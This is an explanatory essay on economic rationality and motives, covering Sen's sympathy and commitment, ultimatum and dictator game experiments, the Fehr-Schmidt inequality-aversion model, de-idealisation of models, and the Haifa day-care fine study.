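Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify three kinds of motive in Sen's 1977 essay: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect her own welfare. If hearing about torture makes her ill, helping to stop it makes her feel better. She acts from commitment when she thinks torture is wrong and helps to stop it even though she would be better off doing something else.

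In *Rational Fools*, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy protests, but admits when asked that he would have taken the small one. His friend asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. This is a fair answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend enjoy the large one. But if he would have taken it only because good manners required it, he would have been making a sacrifice, and he has reason to mind that his friend didn't make the same one.

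Sen concluded that commitment involves choosing against one's own preference. Whether it does depends on what "preference" means. If a person's preferences reflect only her own welfare, she may choose against them when she keeps a promise, and a utility function that measures her welfare will mispredict that choice. If "preference" covers everything she cares about, as Hausman thinks it should, she prefers to keep the promise all things considered, and a utility function can represent her. The second meaning is better for predicting what people do.

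Writing further motives into the utility function doesn't fully answer Sen, who complained that economists use the same ranking of a person's options both to predict what she will do and to judge what makes her better off. A man who boycotts cheap clothes on principle may predictably buy the more expensive shirt, but that doesn't mean it makes him happier than the cheap one would, or that a law against cheap clothes would benefit him personally. Sen proposed that people have several rankings, for example one based on their welfare and another on their moral views, and a ranking of those rankings. This would also describe a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. It is a better account of a person than a single ranking, though an economist who only wants to forecast cigarette sales may not need it.

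### Redescribing the outcome

The standard way to handle menu dependence is to include the missing motive in the description of the outcome. The guest then has three possible outcomes rather than two: taking the last apple, taking nothing, and taking an apple when another remains. If these have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, he maximises utility every time. Economists can treat the garden chair the same way, by separating "sitting in the best chair" from "grabbing the best chair".

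This seems reasonable, since rudeness is part of what the guest cares about. But if an economist may redescribe any outcome, the shopper who failed the test with tea and coffee can pass it, because tea in the first week and tea in the second week count as different goods. The economist can write the date and the rejected alternatives into each outcome, then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to whatever she didn't do. Any behaviour then maximises some utility function, whether the agent is a shopper, a thermostat or a computer program. The function fits past behaviour perfectly but can't predict next week's, because next week's outcomes are new and have not been assigned utilities.

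In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, a man named Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, but he chooses mountaineering over staying home because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences therefore seem to form a cycle.

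Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome, because only the first is cowardly. On Broome's rule, the reply succeeds if it is rational to care about that kind of cowardice. Otherwise, staying at home is a single outcome, and his preferences are intransitive. An economist could not make them transitive by saying that Maurice cares whether the alternative to home begins with an M, since it isn't rational to care about that.

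Under Broome's rule, the consistency axioms again exclude some patterns of choice, but somebody has to decide which differences it is rational to care about, and choices alone cannot settle that. Economists from Pareto to Samuelson had wanted a theory without such judgements. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that reason can't criticise what people ultimately want will think the rule excludes very little. People also sometimes care about things it isn't rational to care about, so a rule about rationality may predict their behaviour poorly.

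For prediction, a more modest limit is probably enough. An economist can fix the description in advance, as in the Allais case, and apply it to other choices too. If the guest avoids taking the last apple because it is rude, he should also leave the last pear and the last biscuit, but take the last apple when he is at home alone. He might do otherwise, so this redescription can be tested, unlike one that writes "an apple on Tuesday" into the outcome after he has eaten the apple.

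### Is selfish economic man a straw man?

Hudík argues that critics who cite unselfish behaviour as evidence against economic man are attacking a straw man, which he names *Homo stramineus*. Even the classical economists' wealth-seeker need not have been selfish, since people can spend wealth on almost anything. He quotes Richard Whately's observation that wealth has no closer connection with covetousness than with charity. Hudík also rejects the charge that a theory open to any motive is empty, because inconsistent choices would count against it. He accepts, however, that testing for inconsistency is hard and that defenders can always reinterpret the results.

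He goes too far, though, in claiming that selfishness was never part of the core model. He has to set aside Edgeworth and Jevons as part of a short-lived phase. He also mentions George Stigler, a leading historian of economics, who described economic man as looking after himself, his family and a few associates. As Hudík explains, Stigler worried that a utility function open to every motive would make the theory a tautology. So at least one major economist deliberately kept a fairly selfish agent to ensure that his theory ruled out some behaviour.

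Boitani disagrees. He thinks many economists still assume rational egoism, and that the predictions and policies they base on it go wrong when people care about one another. The two positions are closer than they look, because Hudík accepts that economists must specify the utility function before they can apply the model, and that this specification probably provides almost all of the explanation. The straw-man defence therefore protects the general theory but not its applications. For example, an economist who predicts that a bonus will make nurses work harder because they want the money is making an assumption about their motives that evidence can show to be wrong.

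## Do people who care about fairness still behave like maximisers?

In simple laboratory games, many people give money to strangers or pay to punish an unfair offer, which a self-interested agent would never do. Most of them still choose consistently enough for a utility function to describe their choices, at least while the setting stays the same. They care about how much money others get and what the other person could have done instead, so the function has to include both, along with their own money.

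### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money, say £10, and lets her decide how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger. The stranger must accept whatever she passes. A self-interested player passes nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive offer, since a penny is better than nothing. A self-interested proposer who expects this offers a penny, or perhaps nothing.

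Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the classic experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), in which people bargained over a few German marks. The economist Armin Falk summarises the results in his lecture notes, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Across 21 games the average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven proposers offered exactly half. In a second round a week later, when the players had experience of the game, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders turned down five of the 21 offers. Experience moved proposers towards the self-interested prediction, but their offers were still far from it.

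Later experiments found much the same. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled results from 875 ultimatum games in several countries. Proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum in 71% of the games, and less than 20% in fewer than 4%. Most proposers in an Indonesian experiment that they cite offered between 40% and 50% even when the stakes were high. 66% did so with the smaller sum, and 57% did when the sum was five times as large, worth three months' income to the players.

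A proposer may make a generous offer only because he is afraid of rejection. Dictators cannot be rejected, so what they give is a cleaner test of generosity. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something short of half and 20% gave half. On average they gave away a little under a quarter of the money. So fear of rejection probably explains a good part of what proposers offer, but not all of it.

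Some of the dictators' generosity may come from a wish to look good to the experimenter. In two "double-blind" studies, designed so that the experimenter could not tell who had given what, dictators gave an average of only 9% and 15%. People also seem to think differently about money that someone has earned. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) note that proposers who have earned the right to divide the money feel entitled to more than half of it, and that responders accept this.

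Rejections are harder to reconcile with self-interest than offers are, because a responder who rejects an offer gives up money and gets nothing back. Responders may be acting out of habit, since outside the laboratory we mostly deal with the same people repeatedly and benefit from a reputation for refusing bad offers. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this by having people play ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. In one condition proposers could see how the responder had behaved in earlier games, and in the other they could not. Habit would have led responders to behave the same way in both conditions, but slightly more than 80% of them demanded more when future proposers could see their record, and they adjusted almost as soon as the condition changed. They understood when a reputation would benefit them, so it is hard to attribute their rejections in the other condition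 to confusion.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most of these players lived in rich countries, and many were students. People elsewhere may have different ideas of what is fair. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported ultimatum games from fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. The self-interested prediction failed in every society, but by very different amounts. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to more than half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

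Local custom seems to explain some of the variation. The whale hunters depend on large crews and have elaborate rules for sharing a catch. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation, and responders there sometimes refused even offers of more than half. A taste for equality can't explain why someone would refuse the larger share and take nothing. So fairness of some kind matters almost everywhere, but an economist who puts it into a utility function can't assume it means an equal split.

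### Varying the price of generosity

None of this shows whether generous people are maximisers, since a single gift can't be inconsistent. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) therefore asked people to divide money repeatedly at different prices. They checked the choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the test that the shopper with the tea and coffee failed.

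The 176 subjects were economics students. Each made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, about dividing 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous partner. A token could be worth a different number of points to each of them, and each point was worth 10 cents. In one decision, a token was worth 3 points to the student and 1 to the partner, so the student lost 3 points for every point the partner gained. In another, the values were reversed, so the student lost only 1 point for every 3 the partner gained. Afterwards, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out, so the students had a reason to take each one seriously.

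Suppose a student divides 40 tokens between herself and a partner in each of two rounds. In the first round, each token is worth 3 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to her partner if she passes it. She passes 35, so she gets 15 points and her partner gets 35. In the second round, the values are swapped, and she passes 5, so she gets 35 points and her partner gets 15. But she could have passed 25 tokens in the second round, which would have given her the same 15 points she got in the first round and her partner 75. And she could have passed 27 in the first round, which would have given her 39 points and her partner 27, more for both of them than they got in the second round. If she prefers more points to fewer, both for herself and for her partner, no utility function fits both decisions.

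A student who passes more tokens when giving is expensive can still be consistent, because someone who always wants equal payoffs has to do this. The table shows what three simple kinds of giver would do with 40 tokens in these two decisions, and how many students resembled each kind across all their decisions.

| What the giver maximises | Tokens passed when giving is expensive | Tokens passed when giving is cheap | Students who fit exactly | Students who fit exactly or come closest |
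|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 0 | 23% | 47% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 30 | 10 | 14% | 30% |
| The total payoff | 0 | 40 | 6% | 22% |

The student who maximises the smaller payoff leaves both players with 30 points in each decision. The student who maximises the total gives everything away when a token is worth more to the partner and nothing when it is worth less. These are very different ways to treat a stranger, but each corresponds to a simple utility function. Fewer than a quarter of the students were perfectly selfish.

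Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions, and for 14 of those, an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed the violations. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious a violation was by how much they would have to shrink the student's budgets to remove it. Only three students exceeded the usual threshold of 5%, and the largest reduction needed was 17%.

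A test like this means little if everybody passes it, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78% violated the conditions over eight decisions and 95% over eleven. In a second simulation, they built artificial people by picking each decision at random from those that real students had made. About 76% of these failed over eight decisions, so the real students passed because each student's own decisions were consistent with one another, not simply because each decision was sensible.

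The students look even more consistent when compared with people in earlier studies of ordinary consumption. In two experiments by Reinhard Sippel, people chose among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, and Andreoni and Miller report that 95% of them violated the axiom. But it is much easier to keep track of two people's payoffs than of eight goods, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more rational about charity than about soft drinks.

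Andreoni and Miller also tried to predict what people did in other experiments, which is a harder test of a utility function than fitting past choices. Their estimates closely matched average giving in several other dictator games. They also predicted that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate in an earlier experiment in which each player could gain by not cooperating, and about 20% did. That range is wide, but the prediction came from choices in a different game.

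In the last session, 34 students also faced five decisions in which they could only scale both payoffs up or down together. Someone who likes more money for both people would always pick the maximum. Eight students sometimes picked less, mostly when their partner stood to get far more than they did, giving up their own money to reduce the partner's. A utility function that allows for jealousy could explain the choices of four of them. Andreoni and Miller could not reconcile the other four students' choices with the kind of preferences they were testing for. Four is a small number, but four out of 34 is a much larger share than three out of 176, which suggests that some of the consistency depended on asking only about ordinary giving.

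Even so, this is the best evidence that people can depart from the self-interested version of economic man and still fit the version that requires only consistency. The experiment defined each outcome in advance as two amounts of money, so Hodgson's complaint doesn't apply. The students could have failed the consistency test, but hardly any did. However, all of them studied economics, and each made all the decisions in one sitting under the same rules.

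### A utility function for people who dislike inequality

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single utility function that would cover many different games. They assumed that some people are selfish and that others dislike inequality, particularly when they are the ones with less. With two players, the utility of an outcome is:

own money − *a* × (how far behind she is) − *b* × (how far ahead she is)

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. The number *a* measures how much she minds being behind, and *b* how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is no larger than *a*. They also assumed that *b* is less than 1, because a person with *b* equal to 1 would be willing to throw away a pound just to be less far ahead.

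Now take an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, in which the proposer offers the responder a share *s* of less than half. If she accepts, she gets *s* and he gets 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is:

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*)

If she rejects the offer, both of them get nothing, and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects if *s* is less than *a*(1 − 2*s*), which rearranges to:

*s* < *a* / (1 + 2*a*)

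With *a* = 1, the threshold is one third. Out of £10, she turns down £3, because she would be £4 behind and 3 − 4 is less than zero. She accepts £4, because she would be only £2 behind and 4 − 2 is more than zero. A selfish responder has *a* = 0 and accepts anything. However large *a* is, the threshold stays below a half, so the model predicts that nobody rejects an equal split or better. It therefore doesn't account for the Au and Gnau responders who refused more than half.

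The model also explains why a selfish proposer might make a fairly generous offer. Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% want at least a quarter of the money, 30% want at least a third and 10% want at least four ninths. A proposer who cares only about his own money, and doesn't know which kind of responder he faces, can calculate how much he should expect to keep from each offer.

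| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Share he keeps if accepted | Average share he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| One quarter | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| One third | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Four ninths | 100% | 56% | 56% |

He does best by offering a third because other people care about fairness. An observer who saw only his offer might think he cared about it himself.

The model does badly in the dictator game. When a dictator is ahead, passing £1 costs her £1 but narrows the gap by £2, which is worth 2*b* to her. If *b* is above one half, she keeps passing money until the shares are equal, and if it is below one half, she passes nothing. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone gives either half or nothing, but 60% gave something in between in the experiment described earlier. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this and suggested changing the model so that each extra pound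 of advantage bothers a person more than the last. She may then give some money but stop before the shares are equal.

That repair doesn't help with Andreoni and Miller's students who gave away every token when tokens were worth more to their partner than to themselves. They left themselves with nothing and their partner with 120 points, when each could have had 30. Nobody who dislikes being behind would choose this. These students still maximise a utility function, the total points for both players, but it isn't Fehr and Schmidt's, so evidence against a particular theory of fairness is not always evidence against maximisation.

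### Did they choose the numbers to fit?

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later accused Fehr and Schmidt of choosing their values of *a* and *b* after seeing the results and then presenting the fit as though it confirmed the theory. Fehr and Schmidt rejected this in a published reply. They had been fairly open in their 1999 paper that they chose the distribution of *a* and *b* because it was consistent with the evidence from ultimatum games. The dispute is therefore mostly about how they applied those values to other games.

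The most interesting of these is a public good game. Each member of a group decides how much of her own money to put into a common pool, which benefits everyone equally. Each pound she contributes returns less than a pound to her, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that 73% of players in these games contribute nothing by the final round, but when players can pay to punish those who held back, roughly 80% contribute everything. In their model, this happens because people who hate being behind will punish a free rider even at a cost to themselves, and selfish players contribute because they expect this. With the chosen values, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that about 61% of randomly selected groups of four would contain the people needed to sustain full cooperation.

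That figure depends on *b* in a way that supports Binmore and Shaked. In Fehr and Schmidt's example, cooperation needs at least one person who strongly dislikes being behind and whose *b* is at least 0.6. They set *b* at exactly 0.6 for the 40% of people who make equal offers, but equal offers in the ultimatum game show only that *b* is above 0.5. A value of 0.55 would have fitted the ultimatum results just as well, and then nobody would have met the condition. An experiment in which each person plays only one role also can't show whether the people with a high *a* are the ones with a high *b*, because a responder's choices reveal *a* and a proposer's reveal *b*.

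The theory can still be useful. Even without a precise estimate of *b*, it predicts that cooperation will rise when people can punish free riders, which a model of purely selfish players doesn't predict. Fehr and Schmidt themselves called their comparison across games "rather crude". As a better test, they proposed estimating each person's *a* and *b* from one game and checking whether those values predicted that person's behaviour in another.

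In some games, such as those with enough competition between proposers, the model predicts the same outcome whether or not people care about fairness. A correct prediction in these games therefore can't distinguish the model from the self-interested one.

### When the same offer gets a different answer

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found a more fundamental problem. They restricted which offers the proposer could make, and varied the alternative to an unequal one. Suppose the proposer has 10 points to divide, and in both of two games he keeps 8 and offers 2. In one game, his only alternative was to split the points equally. In another, it was to keep all 10.

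In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the responder gives the same answer in both games because her utility doesn't depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Accepting gives her 2 points and leaves her 6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6*a*. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so her utility is 0. She therefore rejects the offer in both games if *a* is more than one third, and accepts it in both if *a* is less.

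Falk and colleagues found that responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Responders were more willing to accept 2 points when the proposer's only alternative would have given them less. The same offer looks greedy if the proposer passed over an equal split, but rather decent if the proposer could have kept everything.

Making the function more complicated would not solve this as long as it depends only on payoffs. In both games, accepting gives him 8 and her 2, and rejecting gives them both nothing. Any function of those amounts, however it weighs fairness, envy or generosity, must rank the two outcomes the same way in both games. Ranking them differently is menu dependence, as with Sen's dinner guest and the last apple, except that here a stranger's choice changes what the option means.

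Intentions, too, explain only part of why people reject offers. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Sally Blount in which a random device sometimes chose the offer and the responder knew this. Some responders still rejected unequal offers, although there was nobody to blame, so they apparently disliked the inequality itself. But responders insisted on more when a person had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt conceded that *a* therefore differs between the two conditions. They argued that it should stay the same across games in which people make their own offers, because *a* may partly stand in for a wish to punish bad intentions. The results of Falk and colleagues count against this defence, because a proposer chose the offer in every game and responders still treated the same offer differently.

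A utility function can still describe these responders if it includes more than payoffs. Suppose a responder has *a* = 0.2, so that accepting 2 points out of 10 is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 to her, and that she also loses 0.3 for every point by which the offer falls short of the best one the proposer could have made, up to an equal split. If he could have offered 5, he fell short by 3 points, so accepting is worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and she rejects. If his only alternative was to offer nothing, 2 was the best he could do, so accepting is still worth 0.8 and she accepts. The same function fits both answers because the outcome now includes what he could have offered.

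This function also makes a prediction that could be wrong. If the proposer could instead have kept 7 and offered 3, he falls short by 1 point. Accepting the 2 points is then worth 0.5 to her, so the function predicts that she will accept. But the outcome now includes a judgement about how decently someone behaved, which is harder to measure than money. Andreoni and Miller expected that a theory of altruism might need to include features of the game and its context, as well as the final amounts of money.

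## Can motives be studied one at a time and then added together?

Economists can study motives one at a time and add up the results only if changing one motive leaves the others unchanged. It often does, but a fine or a payment can also weaken someone's sense of duty or give them new information about their situation, and then the sum can be badly wrong. Philosophers of science similarly debate whether scientists can repair a simplified model by putting the missing pieces back one by one.

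### Putting the missing pieces back

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended idealisation because scientists can undo it. In what he called Galilean idealisation, a scientist makes a false assumption so that she can solve a problem, and later replaces it with something closer to the truth. If her results stay roughly the same, she was justified in using the simple model.

One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves. Bohr also ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld added it a few years later. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, point out that Sommerfeld's version predicted details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and that it turns back into Bohr's when the electron moves slowly. Bohr's main results therefore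 didn't depend on leaving relativity out.

Critics object that nobody can put back everything a model leaves out. Sommerfeld still treated the proton as having no parts, and physicists had no theory of its insides until much later. If scientists could trust a model only after comparing it with a complete description of the world, they could never trust one. Luo and Chua reply that scientists need only compare a model with a somewhat more realistic one, and that McMullin himself wrote of "gradually adding back the complexities". This seems right, and it makes the economist's task more manageable. He should put back the motives most likely to matter and see whether his prediction changes, but he doesn't have to list every human motive before using economic man.

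The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak called the repair concretisation. On his account, a scientist states a law on the assumption that certain factors are zero, restores some of them step by step, and treats the combined effect of the rest as a margin of error. Gases are a standard example. For a fixed quantity of an ideal gas,

P = RT / V

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. This assumes that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Van der Waals's law corrects both assumptions:

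P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The number *b* is the room the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and *a* is the strength of their attraction, which lowers it. If both are zero, we get the original law back. At a given volume and temperature, the correction for attraction doesn't depend on the size of the molecules, so a physicist can work out the two corrections separately and add them. Mill hoped that motives would combine like this. But even here the corrections add only for pressure. The effect of attraction on the volume at a given pressure depends on how big the molecules are.

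### Four ways to repair a model

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that economists can usually reverse their simplifications. Economists tend to start with something simple rather than cross things out of a full description of a person, so they have no list of deletions to restore. Knuuttila and Morgan divide the work of repairing simplifications into four kinds: recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating.

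Recomposing means adding causes that the model left out or held fixed. Suppose an economist wants to know how people value a year of life in less than perfect health. Their answers vary with age, nationality and family circumstances, among other things. But age affects family circumstances, so he can't simply add a correction for each. Causes too small to matter individually may also matter together. He can still make progress by including the causes he knows about and studying the variation they don't explain.

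Reformulating a model means changing its mathematics. A well-known model of saving, for example, has two generations, workers and pensioners. Adding children would make it more realistic but harder to solve. In some other models every equation depends on all the others, so an economist who changes one assumption may have to rebuild the whole model.

Concretising means giving an abstract idea definite content. A health service can't use "utility" until somebody decides what to measure. One option is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. This adds a new idealisation, because it treats an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 as worth as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9.

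Economists also make their models more concrete by telling a story about them. One group wanted to explain why wages have fallen as a share of national income in many industrialised countries. In their model, tougher competition could lower this share, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how productivity varied between firms. They chose the case in which it fell and described the tougher competition as globalisation, although competition from online platforms would have fitted the same equations. Their story was more specific than the equations, so it was also easier to refute.

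Situating a model means fitting it to a particular place or use. When economists moved the supply-and-demand model from goods to labour, they began to describe people without jobs as having chosen leisure over work, and called this "voluntary unemployment" whether or not there were any vacancies. Situating a model in one place may not help elsewhere, so an anti-poverty scheme based on a model of behaviour may succeed in one region and fail in the next.

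Knuuttila and Morgan discuss a version of economic man that the American economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Knight gave him perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight to study rational choice in its purest form. Making him more realistic means taking away some of that knowledge, but Knight distinguished two kinds of ignorance. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the odds. Someone founding a new industry may face uncertainty, because she has no odds to work with. An economist can put risk back into the model by adding a probability distribution, but can't do this for uncertainty, because there is no distribution to add.

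Knight seemed to remove only ignorance when he imagined a perfectly informed man, but he also removed reasoning, because someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. He later described this man as a slot machine, without intelligence or any power of reasoning. To repair the model, an economist would have to put reasoning back in, which Knuuttila and Morgan compare with a problem in artificial intelligence.

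### Two firms selling soft drinks

Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, reply that economists often relax one assumption at a time. Their evidence comes from models of markets with only a few sellers. The simplest, named after Joseph Bertrand, has two firms selling identical goods to customers who always buy the cheaper one. If each firm can make a drink for £1 and both charge £1.50, either could charge £1.49 and take every customer. The firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches £1 and neither makes a profit. Real firms with only one rival usually charge more than cost.

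One repair is to let the drinks differ, as Coca-Cola and Pepsi do. Let *s* measure how similar customers find them, from 0 for unrelated drinks to 1 for identical ones, and suppose that nobody would pay more than £3 for either. In a simple version of the model, each firm charges:

price = (3 × (1 − *s*) + 1) / (2 − *s*)

This gives £2 when the drinks are unrelated, £1.67 when *s* is 0.5, £1.18 when *s* is 0.9, and £1 when they are identical. Bertrand's model is therefore the special case of the repaired model in which the drinks are identical, and it is approximately right when they are very similar.

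Hal Varian's 1980 model instead keeps the goods identical but assumes that some customers buy without comparing prices. No fixed price is then stable, because a rival could undercut it and take all the customers who do compare. Both firms therefore vary their prices unpredictably, much as shops do when they hold sales. If every customer compares prices, the model gives the same result as Bertrand's.

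These examples show that some critics of de-idealisation exaggerated how rarely economists do it, but not that the effects of separate changes can be added together. The two models led to separate lines of research, and Peruzzi and Cevolani think it's uncertain whether anyone will combine them. An economist working out the price of different drinks sold to partly uninformed customers couldn't safely add the price rises from the two models. A customer who never compares prices won't leave for a cheaper rival however similar the drinks are, so making them more different does less to keep her.

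### When a fine changes guilt

Mill's way of adding up motives works only if they are separable, so that none alters another's effect. To see what this rules out, let *x* be how often people do something, *p* the size of a fine or payment, and *m* the strength of a moral motive such as guilt. Then:

dx/dp = (direct effect of *p* on *x*) + (effect of *m* on *x*) × (dm/dp)

Here dx/dp is the change in behaviour for each small increase in the fine, and dm/dp is the corresponding change in the moral motive. Anyone who adds the motives one at a time leaves out the last term and so assumes that dm/dp is zero. Strictly, separability also requires the direct effect of the fine not to depend on how strong the moral motive is.

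Suppose a mother would gain 12 shekels' worth of benefit from collecting her child late from a day-care centre, perhaps because she could finish some work. But lateness makes her feel guilty, and she would pay 15 shekels to avoid that feeling, so she comes on time. The centre then introduces a fine of 10 shekels. If her guilt stays the same, lateness now costs her 25 and she has even more reason to be punctual. But the fine may remove her guilt by making her feel that she is paying for a service. Lateness then costs her only 10, and she comes late.

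Suppose 30 parents all feel the same guilt as she does, and their gains from being late are spread evenly between zero and 30 shekels.

| | Cost of being late | Parents who come late |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 15 | 15 |
| Fine of 10, guilt unchanged | 25 | 5 |
| Fine of 10, guilt gone | 10 | 20 |
| Fine of 20, guilt gone | 20 | 10 |

Each extra shekel of cost, whether from the fine or from guilt, stops one parent from being late. As the fine rises from 0 to 10, guilt falls by 15, which is 1.5 for each shekel of the fine. The change in the number of late parents per shekel is therefore:

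−1 + (−1) × (−1.5) = +0.5

So a fine of 10 shekels crowds out enough guilt to add five late parents. A fine of 20 still reduces lateness, because it deters parents more than the guilt it replaces did. If the fine of 10 had removed only 4 shekels' worth of guilt, it would also have reduced lateness, but by less than an economist would predict by assuming that guilt stayed the same.

An economist who ignores guilt will overestimate how many parents come late, but he will still predict the effect of the fine correctly if guilt stays constant and if guilt and the fine together come to no more than 30 shekels, the most that any parent gains by being late. Without guilt, all 30 parents would come late when lateness is free and 20 would when it costs 10 shekels, so the fine would prevent ten cases. With constant guilt worth 15 shekels, the number falls from 15 to 5, so the fine again prevents ten.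 If guilt were worth 25 shekels, only five parents would be late without the fine, so he would overestimate its effect, but he would still be right that it reduces lateness. This is why Mill could hope to predict tendencies even where he couldn't predict results. Mäki interprets Mill's defence of economic man as a claim that other motives have a negligible effect in economic life. But guilt worth 15 shekels halves the number of late parents here, and an economist can still ignore it when he predicts the effect of the fine, provided the fine doesn't alter it.

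### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known test took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many times parents arrived late each week. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents hadn't come. The contract included no penalty for lateness.

After four weeks, six centres chosen at random put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was worth about $2.70 at the time, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed behind received none of the money. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

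The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's weekly counts. The centres had about 34 children each.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine in force | Weeks 9–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

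Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. It rose in all six of these centres, while the four without a fine showed no significant trend, so a general change in the city is an unlikely explanation. Ten centres is a small sample, but the effect is large. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim that every fine would increase lateness, and thought that a large enough fine would have kept parents punctual.

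### Guilt, or information?

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations for the results of this study and concluded that they couldn't rule out either. Many people nonetheless cite the study as evidence that money drives out morality.

One explanation doesn't involve morality. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a purely selfish father would gain 12 shekels' worth of convenience by being late, but thinks each late arrival carries a one in twenty chance that the manager will expel his child, which would cost him 400 shekels. His expected loss is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. When the manager announces a fine of 10 shekels, he concludes that this is the worst she will do. Lateness now costs him only 10 shekels, so he comes late. After she withdraws the fine, he still believes she is lenient and keeps coming late.

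The other explanation relies on social norms. At first, parents saw the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and thought they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a fine, they saw her as selling a service, which they could buy as often as they liked. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore suggested a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admitted that they were now using three norms to explain three facts.

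The weekly counts fit the information story slightly better. Late collections fell from about 8 per centre to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 17 by the fourth. Selfish parents might behave this way while finding out what the manager would tolerate. If the notice had removed parents' guilt at once, lateness should have risen immediately. But one week's figures are weak evidence, and guilt could also have faded gradually as parents saw others arriving late.

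Gneezy and Rustichini describe a separate experiment that favours the norm story. People answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee of 60 shekels. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra, and worse than those promised 1 or 3 shekels. Nobody in this experiment had to fear being expelled. People may simply have inferred from the tiny payment that the experimenters didn't much value correct answers, but it seems more natural to suppose that the payment changed how they saw the task. If so, the moral motive can drop as soon as money is introduced, and a formula for small changes will miss this.

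Under either explanation, the fine did more than change the price. But if the parents were only learning about the manager, it changed their beliefs, not their motives. The Haifa study is therefore strong evidence that a penalty can backfire, but much weaker evidence that it crowds out guilt.

### Payments for waste sites and blood

A Swiss survey provides more direct evidence about moral motives. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported that just over half of the residents they questioned at a possible site for a nuclear-waste store would accept it. When they added an annual payment to the offer, only about a quarter would. Few residents said the payment made the site seem more dangerous. It seems more likely that the offer of money removed their sense of civic duty, although these were answers to a survey rather than votes.

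Later attempts to repeat the day-care result have found the opposite. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) described the situation to survey respondents and asked what they would do. Fines made them expect to be late less often, and when the fines ended they went back to their original answers. There was very little sign that fines weakened social motives. The survey could detect them, since other changes to the story that appealed to social motives did affect the answers.

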